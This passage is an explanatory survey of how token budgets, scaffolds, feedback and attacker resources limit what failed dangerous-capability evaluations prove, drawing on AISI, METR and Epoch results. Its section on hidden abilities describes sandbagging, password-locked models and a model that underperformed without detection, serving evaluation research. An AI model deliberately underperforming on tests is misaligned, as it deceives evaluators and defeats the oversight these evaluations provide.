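The comparisons cover very different ranges of budget, so the last column divides the average gain by the base-10 logarithm of the factor by which the budget grew. TerminalBench gained only 1.3 points, but its budget rose by just 37%, and at that rate a tenfold increase would add about nine points. HealthBench is much flatter, gaining a third of a point with 625 times as many tokens. SWE-Bench Pro is harder to judge because its budget less than doubled.

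The FrontierMath figure is the least reliable because it is based on twelve problems, the error is almost as large as the gain, and the newer models may have been trained on some of the public problems.

AISI's July post gives a much larger figure for software, reporting that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25%. The two results are compatible because they start from different budgets. McFadyen and colleagues count only what a model gains beyond the top of the usual range, which is 7.3 million tokens for TerminalBench and 16 million for SWE-Bench Pro, and most of the improvement comes before that point. The top of the range is also a high estimate of normal practice. For TerminalBench, it corresponds to the longest time limit on any task, 3.3 hours, while the median limit is 15 minutes.

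### How to tell whether a curve has levelled off

McFadyen and colleagues measure how steep a curve still is at the cap by looking at the last doubling of the budget:

g_cap = [y(cap) − y(cap/2)] / log10(2)

Here y is the score in percentage points. Dividing by log10(2), about 0.30, converts the gain into points per tenfold increase in tokens. If a model goes from 60% at 5 million tokens to 61.5% at 10 million, its g_cap is about 5. The researchers treat a value below 1 as a plateau, meaning the last doubling added less than about 0.3 points.

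By this rule, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten models tested on the capture-the-flag tasks were still improving at 50 million. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while most of the later ones kept improving. On HealthBench, every model levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. Two of the five models tested on The Last Ones levelled off, apparently because Claude Sonnet 4.5 had reached the limit of its ability and Claude Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps.

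The rule is less reliable when there are few runs. On FrontierMath, each model made 60 runs with feedback and 60 without, so a single late success adds 1.7 points and raises g_cap to 5.5. A plateau there means that no run succeeded in the second half of the budget. If a model had 20 unsolved runs at the halfway point and all of them failed, the usual 95% upper bound on each run's chance of late success would still be 14%. Runs on the same problem tend to fail together, so the true bound is higher.

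A curve can also flatten because the models stop using their tokens. Without feedback, only 6% of FrontierMath runs and 8% of SWE-Bench Pro runs ended because the token budget ran out. The rest ended because the model kept submitting equivalent answers. On TerminalBench, 34% of runs ran out of tokens. A plateau on the first two benchmarks therefore shows that the models had stopped producing new answers under this scaffold, and a different scaffold might have led them to produce more.

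Some agents stop before their time runs out, so raising the time limit would not change their results. PostTrainBench gives agents ten hours to improve a small language model by further training. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, a post by METR researchers, joelbkr notes that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex models stopped after two to four hours on average, even though longer runs tended to score higher.

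### Separate attempts and feedback

Performance on HealthBench plateaus within one long run but improves when the budget is split among several shorter runs. When McFadyen and colleagues divided the full budget among ten separate runs, the chance that at least one reached a passing score rose from 50% to 78%. On Humanity's Last Exam, it rose from 42% to 61%. On the other three benchmarks, it rose by three to six points, and only when the total budget was large enough for each of the ten runs to make progress. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long one.

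These figures count a task as solved if any of the ten answers is good enough. This overstates what attackers could achieve unless they can recognise a good answer. METR's note on metrics quotes earlier research showing how much the ability to check answers matters. AlphaCode, an early programming model, went from solving almost no problems to solving over 15% with a thousand retries and over 30% with a million, where tests could identify a correct program. Without an automatic check, common ways of choosing among answers stop improving after a few hundred samples.

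Feedback also affects how much a model gains from a single long run. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the model submit further answers raised its score by 25.2 points when the researchers told it whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points when they did not. Feedback made a smaller difference on SWE-Bench Pro, where the gain was 16.0 points with it and 12.7 without.

Dangerous tasks differ greatly in how quickly they give feedback. An attacker can run an exploit and see at once whether it works, but a laboratory protocol has to be tried in a laboratory. AISI suggests that extra compute may help less where feedback is missing, delayed or noisy. A tight token cap therefore probably weakens a negative result more in cybersecurity than in biology. The evidence for this is incomplete, though. Models gained 8.3 points on Humanity's Last Exam from the larger budget with no feedback and no tools,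 so evaluators can't assume that extra compute won't raise scores on a question-and-answer test.

### Longer tasks need more tokens

AISI's July post offers an explanation for curves that rise smoothly over such a wide range. For 78 of its own hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, AISI plotted the fewest tokens any agent had needed against the time a skilled human would take. Tokens grow as a power of human time, with an exponent between roughly 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs roughly five to ten times the tokens. Each increase in budget therefore lets agents complete another group of slightly longer tasks.

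AISI's rule of thumb is that a minute of human work takes thousands of tokens, an hour takes millions and a week takes billions. These figures are rougher than the fitted law. They imply that a week takes about a million times as many tokens as a minute, but even an exponent of 1.0 would make the ratio only 2,400 for a 40-hour week. The scatter around the trend is wide, and AISI has checked the trend only for software and cybersecurity.

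A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first, which distorts a model's time horizon, one of the most widely quoted measures of AI progress. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes at a stated success rate. In the method described in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, evaluators run the model on tasks with known human times, fit a curve that relates the chance of success to task length, and read off the task length at which it crosses 50% or 80%. If the longest tasks fail because the model ran out of tokens, the measured time horizon is too short.

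AISI measured how much a smaller token budget lowers measured ability on its hacking tasks. For the strongest models, the 80% time horizon rose from about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. For one slightly weaker model, it rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

Increasing the token budget twentyfold lengthened the horizon about sevenfold. If tokens were the only obstacle, AISI's power law would predict an increase of at least twentyfold. The comparison is rough, because the law describes the successful run that uses the fewest tokens, while the horizon requires an 80% success rate. Still, it suggests that models given 50 million tokens fail many long tasks for some reason other than the budget, and that ability is still a limit.

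The token budget also affects the estimated rate of progress. AISI had earlier estimated, using a cap of 2.5 million tokens, that time horizons on these tasks double every 4.7 months. For models released in the year before July 2026, the trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. An increase of that size would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about 2.9 months. A developer who uses the low-budget trend to decide when to test again would wait too long.

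Evaluators sometimes keep a low token cap on purpose. METR's note quotes AISI as saying that without the cap of 2.5 million tokens, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate time horizons. A low cap is a sensible way to rank models on a test that has become too easy, but the resulting number can't be used as an upper limit on what the models can do.

### Weeks of work in one run

MirrorCode, a benchmark from the research groups Epoch AI and METR, has the largest budgets in public testing. The model has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. It can run the original, read the documentation and check its version against some of the tests, but the evaluators hold back about a third of the tests for the final score. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* reports that many software benchmarks limit spending to between $1 and $10 per task, even for tasks that would take a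 human weeks.

Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates the same job would take an engineer without AI between 2 and 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. With a $10 limit, the run would have stopped after about 4% of the $251 and failed.

A second article from Redwood Research, *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, separates two reasons a run can be expensive. The model may be doing a larger job, which would also cost more with a human, or its cost may have risen relative to what a human would charge for the same job. The gotree run is an example of the first. The lowest estimate for a human was two weeks of an engineer's time, which costs $12,000 at the $150 an hour METR assumes in a study of AI research tasks. The model's run cost about 2% of that. A $10 limit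 on such a task stops the model almost as soon as it starts, so it doesn't test whether the model can do the work at a reasonable price.

MirrorCode also shows the limits of large budgets. According to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 56%, but every model still failed the most complex programs. One attempt at a large program ran for 19 days and cost $2,600. Epoch AI now limits each attempt on its leaderboard to 10 billion tokens and seven days, which would have stopped that run before it was half done. Since the target programs are public, models may have seen the originals in training, but this can't explain all the successes because some were on programs that had passed a test for memorisation.

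### Why newer models gain more from large budgets

According to the benchmark's developers, whom Clark (2026) quotes in *Import AI 466*, the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% on MirrorCode and managed only simpler programs. McFadyen and colleagues looked for the source of such improvements by dividing the progress between model generations into three parts:

- **Reach** is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two separate runs.
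- **Reliability** is the share of runs that succeed on the tasks within its reach.
- **Efficiency** is the number of tokens it needs to solve them.

Reach improved on all six benchmarks in this analysis (the five above and the capture-the-flag tasks), and reliability improved on all but HealthBench. Efficiency improved on four, with no clear change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. Much of the progress consists of harder tasks that earlier models could not do at the tested budgets. A low cap is most likely to cut off these tasks, so a low-budget test can miss this progress, though it would pick up most gains from doing the same tasks with fewer tokens. AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on between 10% and 30% of tasks, depending on the test.

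In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Tillman (2026) offers a possible reason for the change. Models learn during training to use long runs, and training has a typical maximum compute per task. A model that never used more than 100,000 tokens on a problem in training may gain nothing from a larger budget afterwards, or it may keep improving at a million or a billion tokens. Tillman calls this continued improvement compute extrapolation, and thinks early reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 mostly lacked it.

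A single enormous training task would spoil this definition, since the model would have learned little from it. Tillman therefore defines N as the amount of compute per task below which 99% of all training compute falls. He describes extrapolation beyond N with two quantities. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising, so a model that improves up to 20 times N has a ceiling of 20. The slope compares actual performance with what one would expect from the part of the curve below N. If f is a function fitted to that part, and C is some larger amount of compute, the slope is the number p for which

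f(N) + p · [f(C) − f(N)]

equals the measured performance at C. Suppose the fitted function predicts a rise from 40 points at N to 60 at ten times N. A model that actually scores 50 has a slope of 0.5, and one that gains nothing past N has a slope of zero.

Tillman dates the first successes with compute extrapolation to the twelve months before November 2026, and perhaps only in some fields. This timing fits AISI's observation that models began to use large budgets well around November 2025, but it doesn't prove that compute extrapolation is the cause. Developers don't publish how much compute they spend per task in training, and the newer models may just have trained on longer tasks. Either way, the level where last year's model plateaued is a poor guide to where this year's will, and outsiders can't work out the new limit from how the developer trained the model. Tillman expects compute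 extrapolation to make tests for dangerous capabilities much harder.

### Where more tokens stopped helping

METR's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report*, from late 2025, is the best-known evidence against continued scaling. METR gave OpenAI's coding model 32 million tokens per attempt, its largest budget at the time, and found only modest gains beyond 5 million. It concluded that the models it compared were unlikely to benefit from higher budgets. In March, AISI cited these results as a sign that continued scaling may not hold for all software tasks.

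METR's finding is compatible with AISI's. The model's 50% time horizon was about 2 hours and 40 minutes, and by AISI's rule of thumb a task of that length needs millions of tokens. So five million tokens would have been enough for many of the tasks the model could do, and it was unable to do longer tasks for reasons other than the token budget. MirrorCode has since tested newer models on much longer tasks and found that they can use far larger budgets. METR's result is still useful as an example of evaluators looking for a plateau and finding one.

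Results were similar in July 2026 for agents optimising the training of AI models. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR's *Expenditure horizon* (2026) estimates that a further 1% speedup costs about $2,500 in human labour. It also measures the budget above which humans achieve more than an agent for the same money. After more than $10,000 of spending on agents, this budget was found to be between $0 and $3,000. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real but modest improvements.

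GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 also seemed to improve, but when METR retested their final programs, the gain over the starting point disappeared. The models had only been selecting programs whose timings happened to be fast. This can happen whenever a curve tracks the best score so far and the scores are noisy, because noise can raise the best score but never lower it. A rising curve is therefore not always evidence of hidden ability.

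*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) compares attack and defence using the same model, DeepSeek v4 Flash. The model solved 76.1% of hacking challenges within $0.80 each and 86.4% within $2.10. In the defence test, it investigated recorded attacks by searching logs, and doubling the cap from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. The model ran hundreds of additional searches, but they yielded little information. The benefit of a larger budget therefore depends on the task, even within cybersecurity.

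Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, examined published scores across many models and found that performance levelled off past some number of tokens in every release period, although that number generally grew over time. He also found that making up for less training takes many more tokens. On a set of hard science questions, models trained with a tenth of the compute needed 1.6 million tokens to match a score that the others reached with about 111,000. His data mostly come from question-and-answer tests and compare different models with each other, so they are better evidence that a weak model can't reach some scores however many tokens it uses than that a particular agent has reached its limit.

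METR's staff were also sure that the clumsy models of 2024 would soon stop gaining from extra attempts on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems. Joelbkr recalls that scores kept rising as they collected more data. Scores within a single attempt did level off with time, but the model could see its score while it worked, so a scaffold could run many short attempts and keep the best. According to the post, the limits of token scaling are unclear.

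### When a failure at a fixed budget is informative

The success rate is least useful for judging whether the budget was too small when the model never passes the test. The capability curve is then flat at zero, so g_cap is also zero and the plateau rule treats the model as levelled off, even though it might pass with a larger budget. In The Last Ones, an evaluator who counted only completed attacks and stopped at 25 million tokens would have seen a flat line for every model, including those that completed the attack with more tokens.

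Scoring partial progress solves much of this problem. AISI records how many of the 32 steps a model completes. If the count stops rising after a fifth of the budget while the model keeps working, the failure is good evidence that something other than compute limited the model. If the model is still advancing when the tokens run out, the failure is mainly evidence about the budget. Sol's ten failures on the better defended of AISI's two networks are ambiguous for this reason. In three attempts it stopped two steps short of the end, and whether more tokens would have helped depends on whether it was stuck or still making progress.

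Interpreting a flat curve also requires knowing why it is flat. In tests by Kassianik and colleagues, Sol scored 9.4% on the hacking challenges because it refused in 106 of 117 runs, and Claude Fable 5 scored zero because it refused in every run. A larger budget would not have changed either score, but neither score measures ability. OpenAI attributes Sol's failure on VulnLMP to poor judgement about which leads to pursue, which is more useful for understanding its ability. More tokens help least with this kind of fault, although a model with poor judgement can still succeed by trying enough leads when a verifier can identify the right one.

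The token budget an evaluation needs depends on the length of the task. If a model fails a ten-minute task after using 50 million tokens, that is strong evidence that it can't do the task. Failure at a month-long task after 2.5 million tokens is hardly evidence at all. Joelbkr proposes letting the model use tokens until its performance levels off or, if cost matters, until they have cost more than a human would charge for the task. Few negative results on long tasks meet either condition.

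A result that falls short of this standard still supports the narrower claim that the model will probably fail for anyone who uses similar methods and spends no more than the evaluator did. The value of that claim depends on the evaluator's spending cap. AISI's runs of up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average, so a failure at that level rules out very few attackers, since most could spend more.

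## What a better-resourced party can add

Besides running a model for longer, someone with more money than the evaluator can write better prompts, connect more tools, build a better scaffold, pick the best of many answers, have several agents work on one task, or train the model further on the dangerous task. The fourth premise of the inability argument is that nobody who will use the system can get much more out of it in these ways than the evaluator did. The size of this elicitation gap depends on who the other party is, so the same failed test can be good evidence about what a lone amateur could do with the system but poor evidence about what a government could do.

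### Improving a model without retraining it

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed the techniques known at the time and sorted them into five kinds. Gains on different benchmarks are hard to compare, so they converted each one into the increase in training compute that would have produced it. If a technique raises the score of a model trained with compute C to a level that would otherwise require training compute C′, the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C. A gain of 5 means that, on this benchmark, the technique raises the score as much as training with five times the compute would.

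| Kind | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | Fine-tuning cost (share of original training compute) | Running cost (multiple of usual) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Teaching a model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on factual and mathematical questions | 0.1% | 1 |
| Prompting | Asking the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 |
| Scaffold | An agent that delegates to copies of itself and keeps a memory | Over 10 on a programming benchmark | None | 80 |
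| Choice among answers | A verifier rates 100 answers and submits the best | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | 0.05% | 200 |
| Training data | Further training on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 in science, over 67 in mathematics | 10% | 1 |

Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and fine-tuning (further training) typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used to train GPT-4 cost about $50 million, 1% of which is $500,000. Many organisations that could never train such a model could therefore afford to improve one, if they had the access needed to fine-tune it.

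These figures are rough, since Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and don't have high confidence in any single estimate. The gains can be narrow. Training a model to follow instructions was worth more than 3,900 times the compute on instruction-following, but nothing on many other language benchmarks. But techniques can also reinforce each other. In mathematics, adding a majority vote to the cleaned data raised the estimated gain from more than 67 times to more than 2,000 times.

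Developers have since built several of these techniques into their models. Current models reason step by step and call tools without special prompting, so an evaluator gets those gains automatically and an attacker can't add them a second time. Generating several answers and choosing the best one still helps, at least where someone can check them.

Teams of agents mainly save time. A single chain of reasoning must run one step at a time, so parallel attempts can finish sooner than one long chain. They use compute less efficiently, which suits a party with plenty of money and a deadline. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, an ICML talk, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown argues that multi-agent methods, scaffolds and longer reasoning all raise performance as inference compute grows.

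### How much a better scaffold adds

Evaluators could hardly trust any negative result if every new scaffold helped as much as the one that raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 5% to 71%. But more recent evidence suggests that much of a scaffold's advantage can be speed.

*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Terminal-Bench, whose command-line jobs each have a time limit. The researchers ran OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in two scaffolds: Codex, OpenAI's own product, and Terminus-2, a baseline that comes with the benchmark. Within the standard time limits, the model scored about 20 percentage points higher in Codex. Codex had mostly helped it finish sooner, so most of the gap disappeared when the researchers extended the limits to 32 times their normal length. The same happened with the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, whose gap shrank from 30 points to 5.

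Timeouts accounted for more than half of all failed runs at the standard limits. The share ranged from 18% in Google's scaffold to 68% in Anthropic's.

This is encouraging for evaluators, because a plain scaffold with generous limits can recover much of what a specialist's scaffold would add. But the experiment compared two existing scaffolds on tasks that software can check, so it is weak evidence about a scaffold someone might build next year for a particular attack. It also shows that an evaluator who combines a slow scaffold with a tight time limit will miss far more than either choice alone would suggest.

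Buchanan and colleagues found that flaws in the tasks also caused false failures. Of the benchmark's 89 tasks, 28 needed repair. In five of them, the checking software had often rejected valid solutions, and pass rates on those five rose from at most 15% to over 50% after the repair. Attackers don't have to satisfy a faulty checker, so these failures don't measure what the model could do for them.

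Spending more on a scaffold doesn't reliably make it better. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a survey of evaluation costs, reports that on one web-navigation benchmark, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577 to test and scored 40%, while one built on GPT-5 cost $171 and scored 42%. In a separate comparison, the cost of identical tasks varied 33-fold between agent configurations. A skilled attacker with a small budget may therefore get more out of a model than a well-funded evaluator with a poorly designed scaffold.

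### Sorting failures by how easily someone could fix them

In 2024, METR published guidelines for estimating what a moderate effort could draw out of a model without making the evaluator do all of that work. The evaluator first improves the agent on a set of development tasks, then runs it on separate test tasks and sorts the failures into three classes:

- Spurious failures have an easy fix that works everywhere. For example, a bug cuts off the instructions, or the model refuses on ethical grounds. The evaluator fixes the problem and repeats the run, or counts the run as a success.
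- Real failures have no obvious fix, as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept. The evaluator tries to reduce them on the development tasks but lets those in the final test stand.
- Trade-offs have a fix that would help on this task but might hurt on others. An agent that checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens is one example. The evaluator can treat these as spurious, or try to fix them during development and let the rest stand.

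The evaluators then declare that they know of no easy way to dramatically improve the model's performance, and that another team probably couldn't do much better on the test. This is close to the fourth premise. METR suggested testing it by having another team try.

METR described its recommendations as informed guesses. It had not yet run a full evaluation this way or checked that the three classes behave as expected. One of its examples of a real failure was difficulty compressing everything an agent needs on a long task into the text a model can take in at once, but two years later AISI was routinely using compaction to keep models working beyond that limit. A failure with no obvious fix at the time of an evaluation can become fixable later, and the published result won't reflect that.

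### What evaluators spend and what others could spend

In AISI's example, a model succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 percentage points per doubling. The table estimates what a bigger budget might add by extending that trend. Its costs are based on AISI's average of $10 per run at the 50-million-token limit, on the assumption that cost rises in proportion to tokens. The last column covers five runs on each of 71 tasks, the size of the hacking test that McFadyen and colleagues used.

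| Tokens per run | Success rate if the line holds | Cost per run | Cost of 355 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 5% | $0.40 | $142 |
| 50 million | 30% | $10 | $3,550 |
| 500 million | 48% | $100 | $35,500 |
| 1 billion | 53% | $200 | $71,000 |

The true costs could be several times higher, because the $10 average includes runs that ended early. At AISI's upper limit of $60 for a 50-million-token run, the full test would cost $21,300. With a billion tokens per run, it would cost $426,000 at the same rate per token.

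Some evidence suggests that such a line can hold over a wide range of budgets. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, seven models attacked two simulated networks, and performance rose with the logarithm of the token budget without levelling off. However, McFadyen and colleagues found that two of five models levelled off on the larger of these attacks. In any case, the line must stop at 100%. At 5.4 points per doubling, the model in the example would reach that limit at about 410 billion tokens, or roughly $82,000 per run.

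In *RL for LLMs*, a lecture at Stanford, Brown (2026) says that safety evaluations typically have budgets below $100, while a state could easily spend $10 million on inference. That is at least 100,000 times as much, or nearly 17 doublings. If the trend continued, the example model would succeed every time after only 13 doublings beyond 50 million tokens, so we can't extend the line to find out what a state would achieve. At some point either the model masters the task or the curve flattens, and a $100 test doesn't show which.

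Some evaluators spend far more than $100 in total, but they divide the money among many runs. According to Hugging Face, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, or less than $2 per run. Repeating every test eight times to measure reliability would cost about $320,000. An attacker with a single target can spend the whole budget on one task.

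Long runs also leave less money for repeated runs. Bounding a success rate at 1% takes 299 consecutive failures. At the prices in the table, running a task 299 times with a billion tokens per run would cost about $60,000, or $4.2 million for all 71 tasks.

Attackers can also choose between many short runs and fewer long ones. AISI reports a proposal by Irregular to measure the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. In AISI's example, the short runs need at most 40 million tokens per success (2 million divided by 5%), while the long ones could need up to 167 million. One long run uses as many tokens as 25 short ones. If each short run has a 5% chance of success on the attacker's task, the chance that at least one of the 25 succeeds is 72%, compared with 30% for the long run. But the 5% may be an average over tasks. If the model reliably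 does one task in twenty and can't do the others in a short run, repeating short runs doesn't improve the attacker's chances. An evaluator needs results for each task to tell which case applies.

Besides tokens, money can buy data and compute for experiments. In METR's tests of agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, experiments on AI chips accounted for about 70–90% of the cost of most runs. EconoTimes' *Larger Budgets Lift Scores for Some AI Models as Tests Expose* (2026) reports results from FrontierML, a benchmark that gives agents a wallet to spend on compute and data. As the wallet grew from $10 to $50 and then to $200, the score of Claude Opus 5.5 rose from 45.4 to 52.4 and then to 58.8. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a weaker model, rose only from 25.5 with $10 to 29.6 with $200, which is still far below Claude's score with $10.

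### Whose resources count

A negative result needs to specify which opponent it applies to. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that evaluators routinely leave their assumptions about the opponent implicit or inconsistent. He proposes that they describe the opponent before testing, much as medical researchers commit to a plan of analysis before a trial. The description covers six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money and time. Separating them is useful because a party can be strong in one and weak in another. A virologist acting alone, for example, may have the knowledge but no money.

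Even a lone attacker can afford runs at $10 each and copy prompts and scaffolds that more skilled people publish, so the evaluator has to match the best public method. Brown suggests that an ability that costs $1 million to use today might cost $100 next year. If so, a result that raises concern only about states now would soon raise concern about individuals too.

A state can add experts, secrecy and months of work as well as money. In February 2026, according to Zhang, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction, even after extensive evaluations. Its tests were no longer strong enough to rule out such help to these programs, though Anthropic had not shown that the model could provide it.

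The developer is the main concern when the danger is AI that speeds up AI research. It has the model's weights, unreleased tools, far more chips than an outside evaluator, and engineers who can work alongside the model. METR's NanoGPT result covers only agents working alone, and METR notes that a human working with an agent could do much better than either alone. A small institute's finding that a model makes little progress by itself is therefore weak evidence about what the developer could do with that model.

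What a party can add depends as much on its access to the model as on its wealth. Someone who uses a model through the developer's servers can only do what the developer allows, and the developer can watch for misuse or withdraw access. Once the weights are public, as Zhang points out, anyone can fine-tune the model, remove its safeguards and pass it on, and the developer can neither see this nor undo it. The evaluator then has to account for the most capable party that will ever want the model. However, Brown adds that the weights become relatively less important as inference becomes more important, because whoever holds them still needs the computing capacity to run the model at length.

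A single test can cover more than one of these opponents if the evaluator publishes the whole capability curve. McFadyen and colleagues note that results at high budgets indicate what well-resourced actors could achieve, while results at low budgets show how accessible an ability is to everyone else. They deliberately kept their methods simple, so even their high-budget scores are a lower bound on what a determined specialist could elicit.

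Few developers commit to this sort of matching. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve companies. One criterion is whether a company gives reasons to believe its elicitation methods are comprehensive enough to match those of likely attackers. OpenAI scored 90%, Anthropic and Microsoft scored 75%, and five companies scored zero. Anthropic and Microsoft acknowledge the need to match realistic attackers but give no quantities, so an outsider can't tell how large a budget or how skilled a team they have in mind.

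The policies are even weaker on what happens after the test. Seven of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for explaining how fine-tuning, scaffolds and similar improvements affect their assessments. Ten scored 10% or less for tracking outside changes, such as attackers' growing abilities or the falling cost of elicitation. Stelling and colleagues scored what the companies promised in writing in 2025, and a company may do more than it promises. But a reader who has only the policy and a negative result usually can't tell which parties the result applies to.

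### Whether anyone can bound the gap

The pessimistic view starts from the fact that a small team tests the model for a few weeks before release, while a great many people use it for months or years afterwards. Some of these users are better at elicitation than the evaluators were. To set an upper limit on what users will achieve, the evaluators would have to outdo both today's best engineers and those who will work on the problem later. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggest a safety buffer, in which developers add protections at a lower level of ability than they currently consider dangerous.

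The optimistic view is that developers now do most of the elicitation themselves through large amounts of reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior succeeds on the training tasks. This should already have drawn out most of what the model can do on similar tasks at similar inference budgets. For messier tasks that are hard to score, an evaluator can cautiously assume that with better elicitation the model would do as well as it does on the trained ones. If even that level of ability is acceptable, the size of the elicitation gap no longer matters.

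Some of the evidence fits this view. The gap between scaffolds on Terminal-Bench mostly closed with more time, as one would expect if GPT-5.4 already had the ability and the weaker scaffold was just slower. METR believes a more efficient scaffold would have made its NanoGPT runs cheaper but probably would not have raised the largest speedup they reached. METR explains this kind of limit by comparing research to picking apples. An agent that can reach only certain kinds of improvement soon picks all of those, and spending more money doesn't help it reach the others.

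The argument is weakest where budgets go far beyond those used in training. Proponents have estimated that vast amounts of inference compute might equal six to twelve months of progress. With a small budget, AISI found that time horizons on hacking tasks doubled every 4.7 months, a rate that would lengthen them about sixfold in a year. Yet on these tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, at about $10 per run, lengthened the strongest models' horizons about sevenfold, which is at least as much as proponents expected from vast amounts of compute.

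In Ruiloba Portilla's data, a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much inference compute to perform as well. A party with 25 times the evaluator's token budget would therefore get roughly the performance of a model trained with ten times the compute. The ratio varies across tasks and no longer holds once performance levels off, so it is little help in estimating what a state with 100,000 times the budget could achieve.

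The cautious assumption about messy tasks also needs its own support. A score on programming problems can't be converted into a score for running a virology laboratory, and someone has to decide which trained tasks are comparable. A model may also have an unusual ability that nobody trained or tested.

An evaluator can therefore defend a bound in some cases, most easily when software can check the task, the developer has trained the model heavily in that field, and the opponent can't fine-tune the model and won't spend vastly more on inference. VulnLMP, OpenAI's test of Sol on hardened software, comes fairly close to meeting these conditions. A bound is much harder to defend for open weights, for biology, or against a state willing to spend $10 million.

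### Abilities a model hides

So far, we have assumed that the model does its best. But a model might sandbag (deliberately underperform), or a developer might train it to do badly so that it passes an audit. Prompting is then a poor test, so evaluators turn to fine-tuning, which can reveal the hidden ability.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) tested how well elicitation recovers abilities that were hidden on purpose. They trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. In the programming test, for example, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model imitated poor answers from a 1-billion-parameter model. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password, and compared each method's results with the model's score when given the password.

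On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. Demonstrations on one kind of problem also unlocked performance on other kinds, even those the researchers had locked with a different password. When the researchers had no good demonstrations but could recognise a good answer, simple reinforcement learning still recovered most of the ability, provided the weak answers it started from were good enough.

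Recovery was incomplete when the demonstrations were often wrong or when the model couldn't imitate them well, and adding more demonstrations didn't help. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may be unreliable when the hidden ability exceeds that of human demonstrators. This is a serious limitation at the highest capability thresholds, because few people could demonstrate a full attack on a hardened browser, and reinforcement learning has nothing to reward if the model never succeeds.

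The experiments also used small models with an artificial lock. A model that understood the purpose of the training might resist it in ways these models could not. GPT-6 Astra, a current model, underperformed without detection when OpenAI pushed it to, but that result doesn't show whether fine-tuning would have recovered its full performance.

Fine-tuning also can't replace the other kinds of elicitation. As Greenblatt and colleagues note, it doesn't show how much a model would gain from tools, a scaffold, or a very large training run that taught it something new. Even a small training run leaves some doubt about whether it revealed an ability or created one. That question matters for deciding whether the model was sandbagging, but it matters much less when an attacker can fine-tune the model, because a few examples are enough to make it dangerous either way.

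## Systems that change after the test

The fifth premise of the inability argument is that the system in use is the same one that was tested. Retraining a model breaks this premise, but a developer who releases a new version knows about the change and can test again. Systems that learn from their own experience are harder to deal with because they can change without anyone deciding to change them.

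### Three levels of continual learning

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, call a system frozen if it doesn't adapt its behaviour within a session (one conversation or job) or from one session to the next. They sort continual learning into three levels, according to where the system keeps what it learns:

- **In the session.** The system responds to what happened earlier in the same conversation or job and loses it at the end. Today's chatbots and agents do this.
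- **In a store.** The system writes to an outside store and reads from it in later sessions. Examples are a chatbot's memory, the files an agent keeps, and saved skills (instructions or scripts for recurring jobs).
- **In its parameters.** Experience changes the model's weights, or the architecture of the agent built around the model.

They leave out fine-tuning by a user and new versions from the developer, which are single, deliberate changes.

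Pacchiardi and colleagues describe all three levels with an internal state z, which holds whatever the system carries forward, such as the conversation so far, its stored files and its weights. The response to an input x is a random draw from a distribution that depends on both:

p(· | z, x).

After each exchange, an update rule computes the system's new state from its old state, the input, the response and any feedback. The state never changes in a frozen system, but it can in a learning system, so the same question can get a different answer next month, and two customers who start with identical copies can end up with different systems.

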